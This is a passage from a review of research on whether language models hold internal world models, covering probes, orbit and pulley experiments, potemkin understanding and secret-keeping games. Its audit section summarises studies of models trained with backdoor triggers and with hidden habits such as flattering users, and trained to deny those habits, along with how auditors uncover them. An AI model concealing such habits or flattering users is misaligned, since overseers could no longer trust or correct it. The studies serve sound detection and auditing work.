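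The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With ten examples instead of 100, the trained transformer's R-IB in Othello was 0.862 and its D-IB was 0.363. With 500 examples, its R-IB was 0.578 and its D-IB was 0.853. A single score is hard to interpret without another network's score on exactly the same test.

### Boards with the same legal moves

If these networks don't generalise from the full state, they might generalise from the set of legal next moves, which is all their training required them to predict. Grouping states by their legal next moves merges the three middle positions on the five-position line. The researchers call this grouping the next-token partition.

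Researchers tested the idea by fine-tuning networks to output the whole Othello board. The predicted boards often had discs of the wrong colour, but the legal moves on them frequently matched those on the true board, so the networks had kept enough information about the board to determine the legal next moves.

They also calculated D-IB separately for pairs of states that share their legal moves and pairs that don't. For the Othello transformer, the score was 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed. On the line, the scores were 0.626 and 0.710. All five kinds of network they tested scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves, which suggests that the networks tend to merge states that their original task didn't require them to separate.

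The gap in the line results could also arise because positions that share their legal moves are closer together, 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for the other pairs. A network that represented position as a number, and made similar predictions for similar numbers, would show a gap too. Boards with the same legal moves may likewise have more discs in common. The reconstructed boards are more direct evidence, though it would help to know how often random errors of the same size leave the legal moves unchanged.

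A different training objective might preserve more of the state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a transformer to predict its own next hidden state as well as the next token. This encourages the hidden state to summarise everything about the past that matters for the future. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025), networks that first learned an explicit model of a Rubik's cube represented the cube's state more accurately than networks with standard fine-tuning. Intervening on the represented state also changed their moves more often.

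### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit experiment failed because of the transformer's setup. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins. Each bin had its own vector of numbers, which was random at the start of training, so the vectors of neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than those of distant bins.

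After training, Liu and colleagues looked for a direction along which the bins' vectors lined up in the right order. The best one matched the true coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters. In a simpler problem with V bins and D training tokens, they found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

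Liu and colleagues consider the poor map a "deal breaker", because calculating a force requires accurate distances. This seems too strong, because the transformer predicted positions very accurately, so it must have recovered precise locations somewhere in its later layers. The bins' vectors show only how the information enters the network.

They then gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Each prediction became part of the input for the next, so small errors accumulated and the predicted planets soon flew into the sun or out to infinity. Adding random noise to the inputs during training taught the networks to correct such errors. With the best level of noise, these networks predicted orbits more accurately than networks with bins, regardless of the amount of training data.

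The last change was to limit how many past positions a network could see. By Newton's laws, the last two are enough. If a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity and Δt is a short interval, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) · Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the sun. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the force and the parameters of the orbit's ellipse from the hidden states of networks with short and long memories.

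| Positions the network could see | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with a short memory seems to have relied on forces, as Newton did, and the one with a long memory on ellipses, as Kepler did. The long-memory network made better predictions, probably because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

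The reply shows that transformers can represent forces, and that the original failure doesn't reveal a general limit of next-step prediction. It also strengthens the original paper's main argument, because accurate predictions alone couldn't have shown that a network was using ellipses, and the most accurate network had the poorer representation of force.

Liu and colleagues used ordinary probes on hidden states, not the inductive bias probe, so their results don't show whether the short-memory network would apply forces to a new task after a few examples. Their setup was also simpler, with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass. The formula above can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a weighted sum of the last two positions and the next one, so a linear probe could find the force in any hidden state that held those three positions. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, such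 a representation would hardly count as an emergent world model, because the force follows directly from positions the model already needs for the task.

The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* states that learning the underlying law is impossible without inductive biases like these. The evidence doesn't support such a strong claim, since even the long-memory network's hidden states contained most of the information about force.

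A model that uses bins can still learn something about forces. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept 7,000 bins and a transformer of about the same size. They fine-tuned it to predict forces from 25 labelled points on each orbit, then compared the predicted directions with the true ones. The average cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.337 after plain next-token training. It rose to 0.544 when the network predicted positions relative to the star and also learned how its representation of each body should change over time. This is still far from perfect for a force that always points at the star, and each version was trained only once. Again, the version that learned forces best did not forecast orbits most accurately.

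### Does fine-tuning measure the old model or create a new one?

Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so poor force predictions afterwards might mean either that the original network had no representation of force or that fine-tuning damaged the one it had. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment to find out which. They trained a linear probe on the hidden states of the unchanged transformer, and the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces in solar systems unlike those in training, compared with 0.05 for a fully fine-tuned network.

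Fine-tuning had changed the deeper layers so much that their hidden states no longer resembled the originals. Individual neurons also tracked the planet's speed and its distance from the star less closely than before.

The two methods learned from different data, however. The linear probe had 10,000 paths from the varied solar systems of the original training, while the fine-tuning data contained stars of only one mass. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from the examples rather than from changing the weights. The probe's predictions didn't follow Newton's law exactly either. Symbolic regression found a 1/r² term in them, along with a complicated combination of sines.

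Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn to predict simulated supernovae. Linear probes on their hidden states predicted the explosion's energy poorly, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, so the network must have learned most of what it needed during the test.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* defines a foundation model as a learning algorithm, which turns a dataset into predictions. On that definition, the changes during fine-tuning are part of what the probe measures, and a representation of force that disappears as soon as the network learns a new task is a weak inductive bias. Internò and colleagues want to know what the network represented before fine-tuning, and a frozen network is better evidence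 of that. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) likewise looks for physical information in the frozen representations of video models instead of testing whether a model can learn a physics task.

Results after fine-tuning depend heavily on the original network. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on the same geometric questions about 5,175 cities. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data, and their final training losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that connect cities. The examples used either cities in the Americas or cities elsewhere, but not both.

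On new questions of the same kind, the typical network was right 89% of the time, but on questions that mixed the two groups of cities, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. For most networks, fine-tuning again with the examples in a different order changed the results much less than starting from another network.

Yang and Park also tried to improve two weak networks by training them to imitate a strong one. Copying its next-token probabilities brought their outputs closer to the strong network's but left their accuracy on mixed questions at about 7%. Copying its hidden states raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%. Matching the strong network's outputs more closely did not give the weak networks the internal organisation they needed.

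One proposed compromise between freezing a network and fine-tuning it freely is to penalise changes to its hidden states during fine-tuning. This stopped networks with poor representations from fitting the task by reorganising those representations. Accuracy on ordinary questions, which had been high for most networks without the penalty, now ranged from 10% to 86% and better predicted accuracy on mixed questions. An inductive bias probe with such a penalty would provide more information about the original network.

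The choice of new task also affects what an observer can infer. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, started with a network whose hidden states contained a clear map of the world, and used fine-tuning to add 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. The network could use the new cities in other tasks if it had learned about them from questions about angles, but only in questions about distances if it had learned about them from distances. An observer who had tried only distances might therefore have concluded that there was no map.

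### Learning from examples in a prompt

An outside observer usually can't fine-tune a commercial language model but can put examples in its prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* includes a small test of this kind with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025. Each prompt contained 450 positions of a planet around its sun and the strength of gravity at ten of them, without a label saying what the ten numbers measured. The models had to predict the missing numbers. The test covered five solar systems, and most of the predictions were poor.

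These models could all state Newton's law, and within one solar system the force depends only on distance, so ten values are enough to work out the rest. The test therefore measured whether they recognised that the law applied. It provides little evidence about what they represented, or about the stronger models released since.

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more systematic method. The researchers draw functions from known families, show a language model some of their values in a prompt, and measure how its errors shrink as the number of examples grows. They then calculate how probable the model's predictions would be under different assumptions about the function, such as how smooth it is. The assumption that makes the predictions most probable best describes the model's inductive bias. The method needs only the model's outputs, but so far it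 covers only numerical functions, not world states.

The test in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) is a closer parallel to the inductive bias probe. The prompt shows a random walk on a hidden grid, from which the model can infer which places are next to each other, and then a few examples of a rule that depends on the grid. The model has to apply the rule to a new place. Language models can form a map of such a grid in their hidden states while reading the walk, but all the open-weight models in the test struggled to use it for the rule. The test didn't change the models' weights, so it can't have overwritten the map.

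## Testing whether a chat model has a concept or only the right words

Teachers judge from a few exam questions whether a student understands a subject, and AI developers often give language models the same exams. A correct answer is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) traces this difference to the kinds of mistakes people make.

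### Why a few questions are enough for people

A haiku is a poem with three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. People misunderstand this in only a few of the many possible ways. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question about the middle line exposes the error.

To state this formally, let X be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives each text a 1 if it is valid and a 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f*, is correct, and Fₕ contains all the interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts for which

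if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets every text in S right must therefore understand the concept. This doesn't follow for a language model, because its interpretation may lie outside Fₕ. Suppose, for example, that people misunderstand haikus in only two ways, while a model has memorised the definition but recognises haikus by their mentions of nature.

| Interpretation | The correct definition | A 5-8-5 poem about a pond | A 5-7-5 poem about tax |
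|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Person who expects 5-8-5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person who accepts any three-line poem | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model that looks for nature | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For these people, the definition alone is a keystone set. The model also defines the concept correctly but misjudges both poems. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the façades of Potemkin villages. A model has potemkin understanding if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S but f ≠ f*, and each text it gets wrong is a potemkin.

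A model's score on a random sample of exam questions still predicts its approximate score on other questions from the same source. But people usually want to know whether the model can use the concept in other tasks.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory (such as Pareto optimality), and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They used a definition as the keystone, and 94.2% of the models' definitions were correct.

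The models then had to use each concept by deciding whether an example fitted it, writing an example under extra constraints, and editing an example so that it fitted or no longer fitted. For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, produced words that didn't rhyme when it had to follow the scheme, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

After defining a concept correctly, the models still got about 28% of the classifications wrong, along with 40% of both the writing and the editing tasks. The paper reports the classification rate as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate for yes-or-no questions, so that 1 corresponds to guessing. When models also answered several classification questions correctly, they did only modestly better on further questions.

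A model could fail these tasks because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept. To check this, researchers asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of every concept, then asked each model in a separate query whether its own text was an example. A person who thought haikus had lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables would write them that way and later accept them as haikus. The models' judgments conflicted with their earlier answers in 11% of cases on average, ranging from about 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. A single stable misconception can't explain these conflicts, but a model with a sound concept could also produce them by making mistakes while writing.

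In an automated version of the test, models wrote new questions related to exam questions they had answered correctly. They answered the new questions, wrote versions of their answers containing a subtle error, and graded both. The grade differed from the expected one 31% of the time. For example, one version of Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected this answer, a slip that a person who understands what cousins are could easily make.

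### Criticisms and newer models

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition isn't reliable evidence of understanding even in people. The study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show how often people who define these concepts correctly then misuse them. The post also criticises the doubled error rates, but its corrected table wrongly halves the writing and editing figures, which the researchers had not doubled.

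The formal definition also makes no allowance for slips. A single wrong answer makes f differ from f*, so a poet who miscounts one syllable would have potemkin understanding of haikus. Some of the tasks required difficult constructions, such as a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes. Gemini 2.0 failed all nine writing tasks in game theory but got only 18% of the classifications in that field wrong, which suggests that it often recognised concepts it couldn't build examples of.

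The labels for psychological biases are open to dispute. They came from experts who judged whether the writers of 40 Reddit posts showed biases such as naive cynicism. Models misclassified 31% to 41% of these cases, but Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when writing examples of the same biases or editing posts to add or remove them.

Even recognising a correct definition can be difficult. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes 69 falsified definitions that every tested model accepted. Most were missing a piece of information. One defined a "conversational" system as one in which "the interaction resembles a human dialog" but left out that the interaction must be between a user and the system, an omission that people might well miss too.

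The models in these experiments are now old. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found that the median paper evaluating AI tested a model almost a generation behind the best available at the time. The closest thing to a retest is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which extended the original benchmark's self-consistency test but didn't rerun the benchmark itself. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts that the models had identified in exam questions.

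They corrected each agreement rate C for the rate p expected from guessing:

adjusted score = (C − p) / (1 − p)

Models scored an average of 0.89 when judging examples they had written and 0.67 when judging deliberately invalid examples. The mean of the two, 0.78, equals the score that corresponds to the 11% disagreement in the earlier study, although the concepts and most of the models were different. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.91 and 0.74, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.69, so these models still contradicted themselves.

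In another test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answered it. GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" only about 30% of the time, though the sample was small. The model may also have left the correct answer in the rewritten question and then rightly chosen it. Nobody checked the new questions against an outside answer, because the method measures only agreement between the model's own outputs.

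A model can be consistent and still be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' consistency scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for medical exam scores. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on it. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads would look consistent on many of these tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate this tendency from stable use of a concept.

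### Pulleys

Psychologists have long used pulley problems to study how people imagine machines. Mechanical advantage measures how much pulleys reduce the force needed to lift a weight. With a mechanical advantage of 2, a person needs half the force but must pull the rope twice as far. The number of pulleys doesn't determine the mechanical advantage, since some pulleys only change the rope's direction.

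Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave such problems to Claude 3 Opus and three versions of GPT-4. The models received only the code for drawing each diagram, which lists the coordinates of each rope and pulley. The 810 diagrams had mechanical advantages from 1 to 5. Some contained extra pulleys that only redirected the rope, and the code also included distracting objects unconnected to the system.

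The models gave the exact mechanical advantage 23% to 26% of the time, while a program that always answered "2" would have been right 20% of the time. Their average estimates rose with the true value, which explained 42% of the variation in GPT-4o's estimates but only 4% to 18% of the variation in the other models' estimates.

Much of this came from counting pulleys, since the number of pulleys was the strongest predictor of every model's estimates. After the researchers controlled for this number and other features, a higher mechanical advantage clearly raised only GPT-4o's estimates. Still, the count that predicted the estimates excluded the distracting objects, and irrelevant features such as ceiling height had little or no effect. This suggests that the models picked out the relevant parts of the system, but not that they worked out how the parts acted together.

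To make counting useless, Robertson and Wolff then paired each of 30 working systems with a jumbled one that had the same number of pulleys, weights and lines of code, but with the parts in random places. The models had to choose the system with the greater mechanical advantage, and they were right 80.7% of the time on average. Claude did best, at 92%, and GPT-4o did worst, at 71%, although it had given the best estimates.

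The models' explanations were often wrong even when their choices were right. GPT-4's stated reason for choosing one working pulley system was that it had more pulleys and a longer rope, but both systems had three pulleys and rope length makes no difference. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that a correct action shows understanding only if it comes from a correct explanation. This seems too strict as a test for an internal model, because a system can use information it can't put into words. Robertson and Wolff took the mismatch as a sign that the models had some knowledge of the pulley systems that didn't appear in their explanations.

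A model could also spot a jumbled system from its disorderly coordinates. The last experiment therefore used tidy, connected systems in which pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight. These again had the same numbers of parts and lines as the working systems. The table shows which of three ways of solving the task could find the working system in each experiment.

| Working system compared with | Counting pulleys | Noticing disorder | Following the force | Average accuracy |
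|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumbled parts | no | yes | yes | 80.7% |
| Connected parts that transfer no force | no | no | yes | 50.8% |

The researchers ran the last experiment only on GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which scored 55% and 46%. GPT-4o's score was just high enough to be statistically significant, so they checked whether it recognised particular systems. They had shown each pair twice, with the working system first on the left and then on the right. If GPT-4o understood only some pairs, it should have done well on both versions of those pairs. Instead, the correlation between its scores on the two versions was −0.28, which was not statistically significant. This correlation and the drop to chance count against the idea that the models followed the force through the system.

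The wording may have made the task harder than necessary. The question was which system would move the block with less force, but the wording left out that one of them wouldn't move it at all, and answers that the two were equal counted as wrong. Robertson and Wolff also can't rule out that the models had seen similar diagrams in training. They conclude that output tokens alone aren't enough to determine whether a language model reasons with an internal world model, or how robust that world model is, and they recommend combining these tests with studies of models' internals.

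### Thinking of a number

When a user asks a chat model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, the model replies that it has done so, but the number may not exist. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking "Is the number you're thinking of 1?", then starting again for each number up to 10.

If the model has chosen a number x before the question and answers honestly, it replies "yes" to question i only when i = x. The probabilities of "yes" must then add up to one:

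Σᵢ P(yes | question i) = Σᵢ P(x = i) = 1

A model that always chose 7 would give one probability of 1 and nine of 0, and a model that chose all ten numbers equally often would give ten probabilities of 0.1, so the total would be 1 in both cases. But if a model answered "no" every time because any single guess is probably wrong, the total would be 0, and if it answered "yes" to a fifth of all guesses, the total would be 2.

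Huang and colleagues asked each question 200 times. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was close to zero. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o seemed to pass.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers out of 200 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 40 | 121 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 217 |

When the model had to choose from ten numbers, the total probability was 217/200, or 1.085, with a standard error of about 0.06, which is consistent with 1. But the same model's total was 2.18 for three numbers, 1.6 for five and 0.08 for twenty, so the good result for ten was probably a coincidence.

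The answers for individual numbers are also hard to reconcile with a stored choice. Every trial began with the same instruction and acknowledgement, and a language model computes the same hidden states from the same text, apart from small rounding differences. A number stored in those states would be the same in every trial, so truthful answers would always be "yes" for that number and "no" for any other. The answers instead varied between trials, as they would if sampling decided them when the question was asked.

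A total of one is therefore necessary for a stored choice but doesn't prove that the model stored a number. A model that picked a new number for each question would also pass. To rule this out, an observer can replay a single conversation from the same point with different questions and check whether the answers are all consistent with the same number.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues did this in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), using games in which the model chose a secret word. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word, either the revealed one or another that fitted all the clues. The model passed if it said "yes" only to the word it had revealed.

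They also prove that a model can't keep such a secret if its only input is the public conversation. Suppose the clues so far are "_ _ z z", which fits both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses the letter U. The right reply depends on which word is the secret, but the model's input is the same either way, so the probability of each reply is also the same and the model can't be right in both cases.

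This proof rules out a secret choice only if either word could be the secret after the same conversation. A model that always chose "jazz" at this point could stay consistent by working out the word again from the conversation each time. GPT-4o was nearly this predictable in the number game when Huang and colleagues reduced the temperature to 0.1. It said "yes" to 7 in 89.5% of trials and to all other numbers 9% of the time in total.

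In practice, models without private memory usually failed. Baldelli and colleagues tested four open-weight models on Hangman and on a game in which the model played a patient with a secret illness. The table shows the range of success rates across the models.

| What the model could consult | Hangman | Secret illness |
|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Existing memory systems that store and retrieve past conversation | 0–14% | 0–50% |
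| All its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Short private notes, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The models were reasoning models, which can write a secret down before they reply, but standard chat interfaces discarded this text between turns. Keeping the text made the models much more consistent, except Qwen3 32B, which often revealed the illness in its public replies. Without private memory, the smallest model tended to deny every candidate, while a larger one often confirmed several words.

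Consistent answers in these conditions show that the whole system kept a choice, but not that the hidden states held it unaided, because the choice was in a text that the model could reread. An observer who saw only the public answers couldn't tell whether the model had relied on that text or on its hidden states alone.

A model can also use private reasoning to make up a choice it was supposed to have made earlier. In another test by Huang and colleagues, models had to think of four numbers, rearrange them several times without stating them, and then report two numbers that should be equal. Without written reasoning, most models succeeded less than 6% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials. But the models reported both numbers only at the end, so R1 could have chosen the four numbers at that point and worked through all the steps in its reasoning.

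A model that contradicts itself in a long guessing game may still have an object in mind but compare it incorrectly with others. Huang and colleagues had models think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about whether it was heavier, longer or harder than other objects. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of games, after about 75 questions on average. When the researchers told it which object to use and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Errors in comparing objects could therefore account for most of the failures.

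### Finding questions on which the explanations disagree

The most informative question is one that a rich and a poor internal model would answer differently. Each answer multiplies the odds of one explanation over another by the ratio of the answer's probabilities under the two. Suppose that a model that follows the force would choose the working pulley system 95% of the time, and one that counts pulleys would choose it 50% of the time. Each correct choice then multiplies the odds in favour of following the force by 1.9, so ten independent correct choices multiply them by about 600. But if a model that only notices disorder would also be right 95% of the time, the ratio between that explanation and following the force is 1, and even a thousand correct choices wouldn't help to decide between them. A researcher therefore has to find the shortcut whose answers would be most like those of a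 model with the concept, and design a case in which it fails, rather than only show that the model beats random guessing. The same rule applies to other evidence, such as coherent similarity judgements across tasks or generalisation after retraining.

Shortcuts can be hard to anticipate. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a puzzle about overlapping shapes in which the answer depends on which shape is at the bottom of the pile. Claude Sonnet 4 solved it by choosing the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of coloured cells divided by the area of the smallest box around them. This worked for every example of the puzzle, so correct answers alone could not have revealed the shortcut. A thin ring lying on top of a solid square would distinguish the two rules, because the ring has the lower density but isn't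 at the bottom.

Researchers can also pair a solvable problem with an impossible version of it. A model that applies a standard formula without checking whether it fits will give a number for both, while a model that represents the situation should reject the impossible version. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) uses such pairs for five designs, including a beam and a turbine disk. In both of its main comparisons between an older and a newer model, the newer model rejected more of the impossible versions of every design.

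A number in reply to an impossible problem doesn't prove that the model missed the flaw. One of the older or smaller models noted the flaw in eight of its unsuccessful replies. In five of these, it still gave figures for a state that couldn't exist, such as the forces left in a beam after a load that would have collapsed it. In the other three, it changed the problem to make it solvable. An observer who saw only the final numbers would not have known that the model had noted the flaw. A short-answer test should therefore include "impossible" or "neither" among the options, so that a model that detects the flaw can report it.

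## Comparing inferences from outputs with the model's internals

The accuracy of inferences from outputs is hard to measure when nobody knows the right answer. To measure it, researchers can train a known topic or habit into a model and check whether an observer finds it. They can also compare inferences from a model's outputs with what they find in its hidden states.

### Planted topics

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of five small open models. Each copy brought up a particular topic, such as professional basketball, whenever a message began with a secret code, and otherwise answered like an ordinary assistant.

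To find the topics from outputs alone, the researchers asked each copy 20 everyday questions, and OpenAI's o4-mini guessed the topic from the answers. Their other method, which requires access to the weights, adds an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to make a copy correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?" They trained the adapter on 4,660 copies with known topics and tested it on 100 others. A language model rated the guesses from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that scored 4 or 5.

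| Model | 20 questions | 20 questions with the secret code | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25% | 93% | 82% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5% | 94% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 95% | 95% |
| Gemma3-1B | 6% | 91% | 79% |
| Gemma3-4B | 8% | 91% | 97% |

With the code, 20 questions worked about as well as the adapter. The outputs could therefore reveal the topic, but only in response to prompts that an ordinary observer would have no reason to try. Asking the copies about their training topic without the adapter or the code almost never worked.

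Knowing what kind of secret to look for also helps. In another experiment, each copy learned from 100 news stories about one invented event, and the task was to recover the headline. Asking 20 general questions scored average ratings of 1.98 and 2.25 on the two models tested. Asking the copy for a news story and summarising it scored 3.65 and 4.11, not far below the adapter's 4.22 and 4.56.

The adapter can't read weights in general. One trained on topics scored 1.25 on headlines, where the minimum is 1. Adapters trained to report the secret code instead of the topic failed in all 100 test cases for each of the five models. The method also needs many solved examples. On Qwen3-4B, the average rating for topics was 2.32 after training on 36 copies and 4.17 after 291. Someone investigating a single suspicious model would rarely have hundreds of others with the same kind of secret.

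### Audits with and without access to the internals

Black-box methods have a better chance when a hidden habit affects ordinary conversation, as many do. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 habits, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They also trained the models not to admit to these habits. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model and made ten guesses about its habit. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

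With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. Its success rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0% when a helper model generated many varied inputs for it. White-box tools helped less. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the best black-box tool reached 86.6%. A tool that steered hidden states towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3% across all models.

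The models that were easiest to investigate had learned their habits from documents describing those habits. White-box tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and black-box tools helped modestly.

Despite these results, the hidden states may still have contained at least as much information as the outputs. Some tools revealed the habit in separate tests but didn't help the investigator, because it used them too little, failed to separate evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. Several white-box tools used hidden states from just 50 generic prompts, which may not have activated the habit. The tools might rank differently with a more capable investigator.

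The investigator's success also depended on the type of habit. With chat alone, it found the animal welfare habit in 60 of 64 audits but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64.

### Different histories with the same next token

Even an observer who sees the exact next-token distribution can miss part of a model's state, because a model may distinguish two texts that lead to the same distribution. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small transformers trained on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states at random and produce a token at each step. The researchers had built these processes, so they could calculate how likely each hidden state was after any sequence. They call this set of probabilities a belief state.

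One simple process repeats a cycle of three digits: a 0, a 1 and a random digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees "01" knows that the next digit is the random one, since a random 0 would be followed by another 0. A reader who sees "10" can't tell whether the 1 or the 0 was random. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the probabilities for the digit after that differ between them.

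| Digits so far | Next digit | If the next digit is 0, the one after it is | If the next digit is 1, the one after it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0 or 1, equally likely | always 0 | always 0 |
| 10 | 0 or 1, equally likely | always 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely |

A reader who remembered only the prediction for the next digit would therefore make avoidable mistakes one step later. To avoid them, the reader has to update the whole belief state. If bᵢ is the probability of hidden state i, and the next token is x, then

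new probability of state j = Σᵢ bᵢ · P(x, j | i) / P(x)

where P(x, j | i) is the probability of producing x and moving from state i to state j, and P(x) is the total probability of x. For example, after a single 1, the random digit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If a 0 follows, the two possibilities contribute 2/3 × 1/2 and 1/3 × 1. Both equal 1/3, so after "10" they are equally likely.

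Shai and colleagues looked for belief states in a transformer trained on a harder process, in which every third digit shows whether the previous two random digits differ. The process has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. They fitted a linear map from the hidden states to the belief states. Distances between the recovered belief states matched the true distances closely (R² = 0.95) and the differences between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31).

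The researchers found this structure only when they combined the hidden states from all layers. A transformer can discard such distinctions in its last layer, since later positions don't use that layer's output. An observer with access to only the last hidden state would also have missed them.

An observer could still distinguish the two histories in the table from outputs by adding a 0 to each and comparing the next predictions. The hidden states contained more information than one next-token distribution, but not necessarily more than all the distributions an observer could obtain by continuing the text.

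The processes in these experiments had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the transformers used the belief states to make predictions. In principle, a transformer might not need to represent belief states linearly, since someone has built one by hand that solves the 36-state task without doing so.

### Grammar and probability

Hidden states can also be more informative than probabilities in models trained on ordinary text. A language model's probability for a sentence depends on both the sentence's grammar and its content, so an ungrammatical sentence can receive a higher probability than a grammatical one. For example, people are more likely to write the ungrammatical sentence "The key to the cabinets are on the table" than a grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole.

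Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, tested whether hidden states separate the two. They took 50,000 sentences from news articles and books and made a damaged version of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the originals from the damaged versions, using the hidden state at the end of the sentence. For comparison, they used the average log-probability of the sentence's tokens:

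(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | all earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens and wₜ is the t-th token. For Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of test sentences and about 0.81 on another. Probability scored about 0.6 and 0.69. The gap was smaller for pairs that differ in one detail, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". The probe chose the right sentence in about 84% of these pairs and probability in 78%, probably because most of the other influences on probability cancel out within a pair.

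The probe did worse than probability at distinguishing plausible sentences, such as "The actor won the award", from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the battle", so it wasn't just a better measure of probability. The correlation between its scores and the log-probabilities ranged from 0.09 to 0.47 across six models and three sets of test sentences. Although the probe was trained only on English, it also did better than probability on most tests in six other languages.

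Wang and colleagues also showed the models examples and then asked them directly whether sentences were grammatical. The probe was more accurate than the models' yes-or-no answers for all six models and all the English test sets.

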